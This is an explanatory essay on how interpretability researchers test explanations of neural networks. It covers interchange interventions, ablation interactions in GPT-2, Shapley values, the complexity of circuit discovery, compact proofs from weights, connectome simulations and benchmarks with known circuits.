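Such a transformation can make every swap succeed by performing computation that the network does not. Suppose it turns each activation vector into a pair $(v, r)$, where $v$ is the value of the algorithm's variable and $r$ is a code that identifies the entire input. This is possible because no two inputs share an activation vector. A swap then produces $(v_{\text{source}},\ r_{\text{base}})$. If the base and source have the same value of $v$, the swap changes nothing, and the network gives its usual correct answer. If the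 values differ, no ordinary input produces this pair, so we can define the transformation's inverse to map it to an activation vector that makes the network output the algorithm's answer.

Sutter and colleagues also found such transformations by training. They used Pythia language models and a simple algorithm for the name-moving task. With a flexible nonlinear transformation, interchange accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The transformation also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that can't do the task. On the four-object puzzle, accuracy was above 80% for a random network.

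Not every attempt worked. One wrong algorithm for the puzzle, which stores only the first object, stayed near 50% whatever transformation the team used. They suspect that the transformation wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a perfect transformation exists, but training may not find it.

### Restricting the transformation

Allowing only linear transformations rules out the most absurd results. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, a linear transformation came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. A nonlinear transformation was nearly perfect throughout training, even before the model had learned anything.

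We lack a reason to think that networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether arbitrary linear maps allow too much or too little when comparing brains with models. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view for the Pythia result but say they can't justify it formally.

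Linear transformations can also pass the test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained one on Pythia-1B so that the gender of a sentence's subject would control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model would not need it. But the model has one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that makes plural verbs more likely, and the transformation joined the two. This resembles the mixing of a disconnected and a dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues described, except that here the model may normally use both directions, for different purposes.

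Nobody would seriously propose that rule, so the team's other example is more worrying. When we add 27 and 64, the units digits make 11 and we carry a 1. A benchmark had included the hypothesis that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights stores this carry as a variable, but searches using rotations had failed to find it. The search succeeded when the team also allowed a linear change to just two coordinates. Deleting the plane it found lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random planes left it at 99.1%. The plane can control the carry, but the model adds almost as well without it. The team acknowledges that self-repair could be hiding a larger effect, but the deletion still gives a reason to doubt that the model relies on this plane, which interchange accuracy did not.

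### Asking more of an explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every component unless tests show that the omitted ones make no causal difference. They didn't measure how many explanations this rule would remove. In their network with twelve perfect mappings, no mapping uses more than four of the six hidden units, so the rule would reject all twelve unless further tests showed that the unused units make no causal difference. In the network with units $p$ and $q$, however, the surviving reading uses every unit, so both formulas satisfy the rule.

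Preferring the smallest circuit is less convincing. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra unit should rule out a completely different explanation, and in their experiments size did not narrow the candidates to one.

Testing on more inputs is a good way to detect transformations that have memorised their data. When Sutter and colleagues tested on names that had not appeared in training, the nonlinear transformation's interchange accuracy was low. This is probably the most useful check, because it takes little work and applies to models of any size. However, the false gender rule and the carry both still passed on new examples. Méloux and colleagues had also already used all four possible XOR inputs, so even testing every input, or proving a result for every input from the weights, can leave more than one explanation.

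With random noise added to the inputs during training, the average number of perfect circuits fell from 52 to 29, but the number of readings per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, so the total number of readings went up. The number of perfect mappings stayed at about ten.

### Grouping explanations, or keeping several

Fewer distinct explanations pass the same causal tests if those that differ only in wording count as one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this rule, the two XOR formulas are the same explanation, because any units that fit one formula also fit the other with the labels reversed.

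The method tests whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm in either. It makes variants of each network by changing components outside the circuit for the task, which shouldn't affect the algorithm. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither the variant nor the other network should be consistently closer, and the score approaches 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

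The team tested this on transformers built to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high against each other. The sorting procedures averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. On the name-moving task, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

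This is good evidence that the method can tell some algorithms apart, and it could show when a result from one network should carry over to another. It is less useful for choosing among explanations of a single network. Sun and Toneva need to know which components are outside the circuit to make the variants, but Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny network.

The remaining reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms, and choose whichever is convenient. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view reasonable if an explanation only has to predict or control the network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend alignment search on the same grounds.

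The pragmatic view works for the two XOR formulas, because they give the same result for every swap and anyone can use either. It doesn't work for Mahale's circuits, because someone who wants to change how GPT-2 picks a name has to decide whether to edit the early layers or the late ones, and an explanation that identifies the wrong layers will fail by the pragmatic view's own standard.

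## Could testing every combination, or reading the weights, settle the question?

Most of the experiments so far changed one component, or one chosen group, and left several explanations open. An experimenter with full access could also ablate every combination of components to reveal any hidden backups, or read the algorithm from the weights, since they determine everything the network does. Both methods work in very small networks but become impractical well before the network is as large as a language model.

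### Two components that look useless

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, $A$ and $B$. In one network either component is enough, and in another the behaviour needs both.

| Components left intact | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | Works | Works |
| Only $A$ | Works | Fails |
| Only $B$ | Works | Fails |
| Neither | Fails | Fails |

In the first network, ablating $A$ or $B$ alone changes nothing, but ablating both destroys the behaviour. An experimenter who tested them only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network needs neither. Testing pairs reveals this redundancy, but it would miss redundancy among three interchangeable components, because ablating any two would leave the third intact.

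GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. They form $144 \times 143 / 2 = 10{,}296$ pairs, so testing every pair on 1,000 prompts takes about 10 million runs, which is feasible for a model this small. There are 487,344 groups of three heads, and $2^{144}$, or about $2.2 \times 10^{43}$, subsets of any size. A computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need roughly $7 \times 10^{26}$ years to test them all on one prompt with one choice of replacement value. The model also has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form about 679 million pairs.

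### How much does one head's effect depend on the others?

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of patching even a single component depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Experimenters can patch in two ways. In noising, they run the model on the original prompt and give one component the value it takes on a corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run the model on the corrupted prompt and restore one component to its original value.

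Let $Y(m, r)$ be the output when the model runs on prompt $r$ but the component takes its value from prompt $m$, with $o$ for the original prompt and $c$ for the corrupted one. Then

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(o,o) - Y(c,o), \qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y(o,c) - Y(c,c)$$

and the interaction is the first minus the second. Take the two small networks above, count success as 1 and failure as 0, and suppose the corrupted prompt removes the signal from both components. Where either component is enough, noising $A$ has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. Where the network needs both, the two effects are swapped and the interaction is +1.

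The team measured this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on the name-moving task, using the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names as the output. One name mover head had the largest denoising effect, 2.575, but its interaction was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. Most studies use noising, so they would underrate this head.

Denoising misses other heads. Nine heads help the model detect that a name has been repeated. Noising ranked all nine among the top 26 heads, but denoising ranked only one of them that high. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so there was no repetition to detect, and restoring one of these heads by itself had almost no effect.

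Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the rest of the computation is linear, and that it tends to be small if the two prompts produce similar activations. When the prompts differed by one word in a grammar task, the rankings of GPT-2 small's heads from noising and denoising had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was only 0.15 on the name-moving task in GPT-2 medium with the more heavily corrupted prompts. Swapping only the names kept the prompts more similar and shrank the interactions, but four heads that help detect the repeated name also fell out of the top 26.

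Groups of heads interact too. Wang and colleagues' published circuit for this task has 26 heads. Ablating them lowered the logit gap by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added up, ablating all 144 would lower the gap by 6.19, but it lowered the gap by only 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit therefore lowers the gap by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and raises it by about 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so neither figure alone shows whether these heads contribute to the task.

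Joint ablation also changes the account of the backup heads. Wang and colleagues found that four of them behave much like name movers. With the patches used here, three of the four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. Other heads behaved more like backups, which no measurement of a single head in the intact network could have shown. When the name movers were ablated, the effect of one rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from lowering the gap's value by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

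The joint effect of a group equals the sum of the single effects plus a correction for every pair, every group of three, and so on up to the whole group. The circuit's 26 heads require 325 corrections for pairs, 2,600 for groups of three, and about 67 million in total. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) confirms that patching one head at a time cannot, in general, detect an interaction between two heads, and identifies which kinds of interaction this method misses for several ways one head can feed another.

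A practical compromise is to ablate groups of heads that do the same job. The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven such groups, which have only 128 combinations. But Wang and colleagues had to work out by hand what the heads do before grouping them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues leave open whether a program could do the same for a less tidy circuit.

### What does a Shapley value average away?

Another approach samples many combinations and gives each component a single score. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the components to an empty network one at a time, in random order, and recording how much performance changes when component $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

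$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $S$ is the set of components added before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the performance with only $S$ intact. If the empty network scores zero, the components' values add up to the performance of the intact network.

When either component is enough, the one added first raises performance from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. This corrects the impression from single ablations that both are useless. When the network needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again has a value of ½. Shapley values therefore can't distinguish redundant components from components that only work together, although ablating one component leaves performance at 1 in the first case and reduces it to 0 in the second.

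In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag tried the method on a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had built the network, which scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They first removed its neurons and connections one at a time. Cutting the connection from output neuron 0 to itself did the most damage. Yet removing neuron 0, including that connection and ten others, did no harm.

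Neuron 0 represents the action "do nothing". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 wins the competition with the other actions and the player freezes. Cutting the exciting input as well restores normal play. Four neurons in this network were enough to produce the Sprague effect, first described in cats, in which a second lesion repairs the damage from a first.

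The Shapley analysis, which used 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 as the most important and traced its importance to the self-connection. It also gave the exciting input a large negative value, which single lesions had missed. That value is an average over two situations. In the intact network, the input does no harm because the self-connection suppresses its effect, but when the self-connection is missing, the input ruins the game. To discover this, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to measure interactions between pairs of connections, then examine the neurons' activity to find out why those two interacted. They say that a Shapley value indicates how much a component contributes, not what it computes.

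Shapley values are useful for deciding which components to examine. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* (2020) applied the method to stroke patients, with 11 bundles of nerve fibres and the rest of the brain as the components. The method has another weakness in language models. It averages a component's effect over random orders, and at a typical step half of the components are missing, so much of the average comes from states far off-distribution. An attention head's Shapley value may therefore mostly describe its effect in a badly damaged network.

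### Is there a faster way to search?

A huge number of combinations does not prove that a search is hard. There are more than $10^{249}$ ways to order 144 numbers, but a computer sorts them almost instantly because it doesn't try every ordering. Someone might find a similar method for circuits.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, investigate whether such methods can exist for MLPs, treating each neuron as a component. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Several of the problems they study are NP-hard, so a method that was fast in all cases would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

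| Question about a network | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the right output alone? | Hard | Harder still |
| Is there a set of at most $u$ neurons whose ablation changes the output? | Hard | Hard |
| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | Fast | Unknown |
| What is one circuit that works alone, and one neuron it can't lose? | Fast | Unknown |

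The columns in the first row differ because we can check a circuit proposed for one input with a single run, but checking one intended for every input means looking for a counterexample among all of them. That search can itself be hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

Finding a small circuit remains hard even in shallow networks, and no fast method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Restricting the search to a few candidates helps. Checking whether an answer stays the same under every possible ablation within a group of 12 neurons takes at most 4,096 runs, however large the network is. This made Yavuz's study of two-step questions feasible.

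The fast method for the last row of the table deletes neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restores the last one deleted. The remaining neurons form a working circuit, and the restored neuron is essential to it. The others may not be essential, and deleting in a different order may produce a different circuit. Popular circuit discovery programs work in much the same way, so Adolfi and colleagues expect them to find circuits that work but contain unnecessary parts.

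The same barrier exists for brains. Ramaswamy (2019), in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, imagines an experimenter who knows an animal's complete wiring and can silence any set of its neurons. Unless P = NP, finding the smallest set that supports a behaviour would still, in the worst case, take a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. An animal's lifespan is a much stricter limit. Most of the species Ramaswamy considers have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives, so an experimenter running one trial per second couldn't silence each neuron even once. An artificial network doesn't age, and many copies can run at the same time.

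### What worst-case hardness does not imply

These worst-case results show that any fast method would fail on some networks. The proofs construct such networks by translating known hard problems into neurons and weights, but they don't show that gradient descent ever produces networks like these. Problems of the same formal difficulty arise routinely in scheduling and chip design, and software often solves large examples because they are easier than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the same software can be used for the single-input questions.

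They accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing searches produce circuits that vary, fail on new inputs and contain unnecessary parts. This is weak evidence. Méloux and colleagues showed that circuits also vary because of small samples and arbitrary settings, which have nothing to do with computational hardness. Researchers also rarely need the smallest possible circuit, since one that is slightly too large can still be a good explanation.

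*Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter about what neuroscience and machine learning can learn from each other, calls the complexity barriers "insurmountable". The proofs justify that word only for a method that must succeed on every network. The essay is more convincing when it lists limits that both fields have run into in practice. An intervention can lead researchers to assign a function to the wrong part, an edit outside the supposed location can change the behaviour just as well, and a simplified description can fit the data it came from but fail on new data. The essay therefore warns against expecting neuroscience's tools to explain artificial networks, and adds that the same evidence should worry neuroscientists who use them on brains.

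### What can someone read from the weights?

Reading the weights avoids the search through combinations. It also avoids sampling inputs, because an argument from the weights can cover inputs nobody has run. Researchers have recovered most of an algorithm this way in small networks, including ones that do modular addition.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned such a reading into mathematical proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head and no MLP layer, and represents each token by a vector of 32 numbers. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

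Information can reach the output of such a model by only two routes, through the attention head or around it. Multiplying the weight matrices along these routes gives a few tables with 64 rows and 64 columns. One table lists how strongly each possible last number attends to each other number. Another lists what attending to a number adds to each answer's logit, and a third lists what the last number adds by the route around the head.

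The tables are easy to interpret. Attention barely depends on the last number, but each increase of 1 in the number attended to multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the second table, the largest entry in nearly every row is on the diagonal, so attending to 50, for example, mainly raises the logit for 50. The route around the head contributes little. The model thus finds the maximum by attending mostly to the largest number and copying it.

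### From a reading to a proof

Running a model on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ inputs would prove its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs that need less computation, and used their reading of the model to decide which cases they could skip.

The main shortcut works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. An input with four different numbers can be replaced by simpler inputs that keep its largest and last numbers but fill the remaining places with copies of at most one other number from the original. If the model gets all of these simpler inputs right, it must also get the original right. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. With the tables precomputed, each case takes little computation.

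Still shorter proofs replace parts of the tables with simple approximations, such as "attention depends only on the size of the number attended to". To allow for the approximation error, these proofs assume that the unexplained part takes the worst possible value for the model's performance, and count only the inputs that the model would still get right.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
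|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention table | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder error estimates | $2.1 \times 10^{6}$ | 34.9% |

These figures are averages over the 151 models, and the operation counts are rounded to powers of two. The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. The team tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally used more of the explanation and guaranteed less. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention table fitted the simple pattern more closely, so a tight guarantee is some evidence that the explanation is accurate.

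The team also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour, given the proof's assumptions. Running every input leaves 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers, while the second proof leaves about 16,000.

A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy covers every input in the task, including those nobody has run, which no sample of prompts could do with certainty. But it doesn't identify the mechanism behind that accuracy. The proof with the strongest guarantee contains no explanation, and two explanations that differ only in wording, like the two formulas for XOR, would support the same proof.

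Other guarantees are narrower. *Certified Circuits* describes work by Hadad and colleagues (2026) that uses verification software to certify that a given circuit stays faithful when the input changes slightly. This extends a test from single inputs to small regions around them, but not to inputs further away.

### Why larger models resist

A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to prove a claim by running them all. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around $10^{94}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens. Reading the weights also becomes harder. GPT-2 small has $13^{12}$ routes from input to output, or about 23 trillion, even if we count only attention heads and let information pass through one head or none in each of the 12 layers. MLP layers lie between the attention layers, so the experimenter can't simply multiply the matrices together.

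A more basic difficulty is that one unit often has several roles. Three features stored in two neurons, in directions 120 degrees apart, show what this does to the weights. Suppose a later unit is meant to detect feature 1, $f_1 = (1, 0)$, and so reads the two neurons with weights 1 and 0. Multiplying these weights by each feature's direction gives the unit's effective connection to that feature:

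$$f_1:\ 1, \qquad f_2:\ -0.5, \qquad f_3:\ -0.5$$

The negative connections from features 2 and 3, which researchers call interference weights, exist only because the features overlap, but someone reading the weights would conclude that these features inhibit the unit. If feature 1 never appears with the others, and the unit sets negative sums to zero, the negative connections never change anything. A reader can't tell from the weights alone whether these connections matter, because that depends on which features occur together in the inputs.

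In a large model, most effective connections could be of this kind. Suppose 10,000 features share 1,000 dimensions in random directions. Two features typically overlap by about 0.03, so a unit tuned to one feature has a connection of strength 1 to it and weak connections to the other 9,999. If 20 of those others are active, their contributions usually mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.14. If all 20 pushed the same way, the total would be 0.63. An experimenter who deletes the weak connections as noise may be right almost all the time, but a proof has to cover the rare cases where their contributions add up instead of canceling.

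Gross and colleagues met this problem even in their tiny models. The attention table is the product of several weight matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole table has only a small error. Approximating each matrix separately would have shortened the proof, but the worst-case errors multiplied into an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up.

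They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying. The model represents 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so the directions for different numbers have to overlap. The team could see from the finished table that copying works, but they didn't understand how the weights keep the numbers apart, so they had to multiply the matrices out in full. One remedy they suggest is to argue about typical errors instead of the worst ones, which would give up the certainty of a proof but might allow the method to work on larger models.

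### A complete wiring diagram is not enough for a brain

Neuroscientists are now getting something like the weights of a brain from connectomes, which are maps of every neuron and synapse in a nervous system. The map of the adult fruit fly's central brain contains more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections.

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built a simulation from this map. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection, and the predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The only adjustable number was the effect of a single synapse.

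The team used the simulation to predict which types of neuron make a fly extend its proboscis, the feeding tube, and then used light to activate 106 types in living flies. Of the 11 types predicted to cause extension, 10 did. Of the 95 predicted not to, four caused some extension. The wiring clearly mattered, because stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons always activated the motor neuron for feeding in the original simulation, but did so in only one of 100 versions with shuffled connection strengths.

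Some of the mistakes come from facts that the map leaves out. In the simulation, neurons are silent unless something excites them, so activating an inhibitory neuron has no effect when nothing else is active. The simulation therefore missed one neuron type that causes feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting a neuron that inhibits others. Another type seems to need neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the simulation doesn't include.

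Results from the worm *C. elegans* are less encouraging. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 animals. They compared the responses with a simulation based on the worm's connectome. Pairs with a strong predicted response did tend to respond more, but $R^2$ for the predicted sizes was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate.

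Fitting the strength and sign of every known connection to the data improved the agreement, but it remained poor, partly because neurons also release signals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, the wiring predicted the responses somewhat better, but still not well. The fly simulation's task was easier because it only had to predict whether a well-studied circuit would produce a behaviour, not the size of every response in the worm's head.

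Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, therefore propose measuring an "effectome", a map of how strongly each neuron actually affects each other neuron. Recording activity alone can't provide this, because two neurons may fire together only because a third drives both. Suppose $X$ receives a random laser signal $L$ and an unrecorded input $Z$, while $Y$ receives only $Z$:

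$$X = L + Z, \qquad Y = Z$$

$X$ has no effect on $Y$, but if $L$ and $Z$ are independent and have equal variance, an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $X$ gives an effect of 0.5. The experimenter controls the laser, so its signal $L$ is unrelated to $Z$. Dividing the covariance of $L$ and $Y$ by the covariance of $L$ and $X$ therefore gives the correct effect, 0.

A fly's brain has about ten billion pairs of neurons, far too many to estimate every pair's effects from scratch. The wiring diagram helps because only about 0.01% of the pairs share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues start by assuming that unconnected pairs have almost no direct effect on each other, then revise that assumption where the data contradict it. In simulations, this reduced the error by at least a factor of ten. They have yet to try it on living flies, and their model is linear, so the effects they estimate with it will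 probably change with the state of the brain.

In an artificial network, the strength of a direct connection is its weight, so nobody has to estimate it, and no signals travel outside the wiring. But the effect of one unit on another still depends on the network's state. Suppose $X$ feeds a unit that computes $\max(0,\ X - 3)$, which in turn feeds $Y$ with a weight of 2. Raising $X$ from 1 to 2 leaves $Y$ unchanged, while raising it from 4 to 5 raises $Y$ by 2. The weights are the same in both cases, but no single number for the effect of $X$ on $Y$ would be right for both.

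## Do perturbation methods find the right mechanism when the answer can be checked?

Nobody knows for certain how GPT-2 chooses a name, so researchers can check a proposed circuit only against further experiments on GPT-2. They can test the methods themselves on a system whose mechanism they already know, such as a computer chip or a network trained to contain a particular circuit. When the mechanism is unknown, they can still use a method to make predictions and count how many come true.

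### Lesions in a microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, with minor differences, in the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped its connections, which made an accurate simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviours.

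"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" damaged each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether the chip could still start each game and draw its first picture.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three fail | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors on the chip. Someone who reasoned as in a lesion study might conclude that the 186 transistors include some specific to Donkey Kong and others specific to Space Invaders. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading" because the transistors carry out small steps of logic and arithmetic that any program may use.

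Suppose Donkey Kong adds 3 and 1 while it starts, and Pitfall adds 2 and 1. In binary, 11 + 01 requires carrying a 1, but 10 + 01 doesn't. If a damaged transistor loses the carry, 3 + 1 becomes 2 and Donkey Kong may fail to start, while 2 + 1 is still 3. The transistor then looks specific to Donkey Kong, although its function is to carry and Pitfall might need it a moment after its first picture appears. Forcing a transistor on can also hide its importance, because this has no effect if the transistor would have been on throughout the start-up anyway.

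*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had made a similar point with a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer, picks out the few with a faulty display, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. The card is necessary for the display, but the neuropsychologist still doesn't know how the computer works.

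A processor differs from a brain in ways that might make the test unfair. Engineers designed it, it has only one type of transistor, and it neither learns nor adapts to damage. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences call for caution but see little reason to expect the methods to do better on brains. Some differences, such as the lack of noise, should have made the chip easier to study.

The choice of behaviours is a more serious weakness. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that depend on one kind of computation, whereas starting a video game involves many, and nobody played these games. Jonas and Kording say that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. If the task had been addition, removing a transistor that handles the carry would have spoiled exactly the sums that need one, and an experimenter could probably have worked out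 what the transistor does. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against combining lesions with a badly chosen task than against lesions in general.

### Testing the tools on artificial networks

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes trained networks as a better test of neuroscience's methods than a processor. The networks' units add up weighted inputs from many other units and work in parallel, roughly as neurons do, so more of those methods apply. Experimenters also can't blame a method's failure on activity they didn't record.

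Lindsay prefers to use networks whose algorithm nobody knows. Analysts who know the answer may reach it through that knowledge rather than through the method. People who build test cases by hand also tend to build the tidy mechanisms they expect to find.

When the right answer isn't known, Lindsay would grade a method by what its results lead to. The lowest grade is for results nobody can interpret, and the next is for those that offer only a vague intuition. A method does better if it suggests a specific experiment, and gets the top grade if that experiment comes out as predicted. For example, a method might split the activity of a digit-recognition network into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect noise in the image. It would get the top grade if removing the noise patterns improved recognition, as predicted. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and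 networks in advance and report every result, since otherwise readers would hear mostly about the successes.

Some predictions from networks have also been confirmed in animals. In a study that Lindsay later reviewed, a team trained thousands of artificial agents to manipulate an object, then silenced the units that represented the value of a situation or the choice of action. The agents' performance depended on these units, and experiments on mice confirmed that similar representations emerge and play a role in the brain. Lindsay cautions that without such experiments, a mechanism found in a network is only indirect evidence that the brain uses the same one.

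But a successful prediction doesn't guarantee that the proposed mechanism is right. An intervention can work through a planted pathway that the network doesn't normally use, and in small networks thousands of explanations can fit the same behaviour. So despite Lindsay's reservations, we also need tests in which the correct mechanism is already known.

### Building a network around a known circuit

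The tool Tracr compiles a program, written in a simple language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. Since the program specifies every step, researchers know exactly which components matter and why. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench*, the compiled transformers look very little like trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features share directions in activation space.

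Gupta and colleagues used Tracr's programs as blueprints for training more realistic transformers. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a new network and trained the network to match the program's answers under interchange interventions.

This training has a loophole. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$, and the network adds up three components:

$$A = 3x + 2, \qquad B = x, \qquad C = -x, \qquad y = A + B + C$$

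Only $A$ is supposed to be in the circuit. When the input is 1, the network correctly outputs 5. Replacing $A$ with its value from an input of 4 gives $14 + 1 - 1 = 14$, which matches the program's output after the same swap. The network passes every test of $A$. But replacing only $B$ with its value from the input of 4 gives $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$, so a component outside the circuit can change the answer.

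To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues also swapped components outside the circuit during training and penalised the network if the output changed. They trained the 16 main models until every swap, inside or outside the circuit, had the required result on the validation data. Of the 86 models in the full collection, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one is based on a simplified version of the circuit for GPT-2's name-moving task.

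When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the imposed circuits affected the output, which supported the circuits. When they used zeros instead, some components outside the circuits also had an effect. They accept that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that researchers widely distrust zeroing.

### How well do the methods recover the circuit?

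Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit discovery methods on the 16 main models. ACDC patches connections one at a time and discards those that hardly affect the output. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask to select components (p ≈ 0.0004). Knowing the true circuits revealed this difference. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two methods.

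The basic version of edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did poorly. The version with integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, did about as well as ACDC.

These models are probably easier to analyze than ordinary ones in some respects. Each performs one small task and has too few features for them to overlap much. Training with swaps has also prepared the later layers for the mixed states that patching creates, so patching may be less likely to produce misleading effects than in an ordinary network.

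But the models can also be harder for methods based on gradients. Their gradients were very small, perhaps because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfection. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these models won't be reliable on a large language model. This doesn't follow for basic attribution patching, which may have failed because of how they trained the models.

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also includes a model trained to perform the name-moving task with a known circuit. For this model, it scores each method by AUROC, which measures how well the method ranks the circuit's connections above the others.

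For ordinary language models, where the true circuit is unknown, the benchmark scores how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the experimenter patches everything else. Its faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the logit gap between the original prompt's answer and the replacement prompt's answer, and the empty circuit has every component patched. If the gap is 4 in the model, −2 in the empty circuit and 2.5 in the proposed circuit, then $f = 4.5/6 = 0.75$. The circuit–model distance (CMD) averages the gap between $f$ and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is best.

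| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

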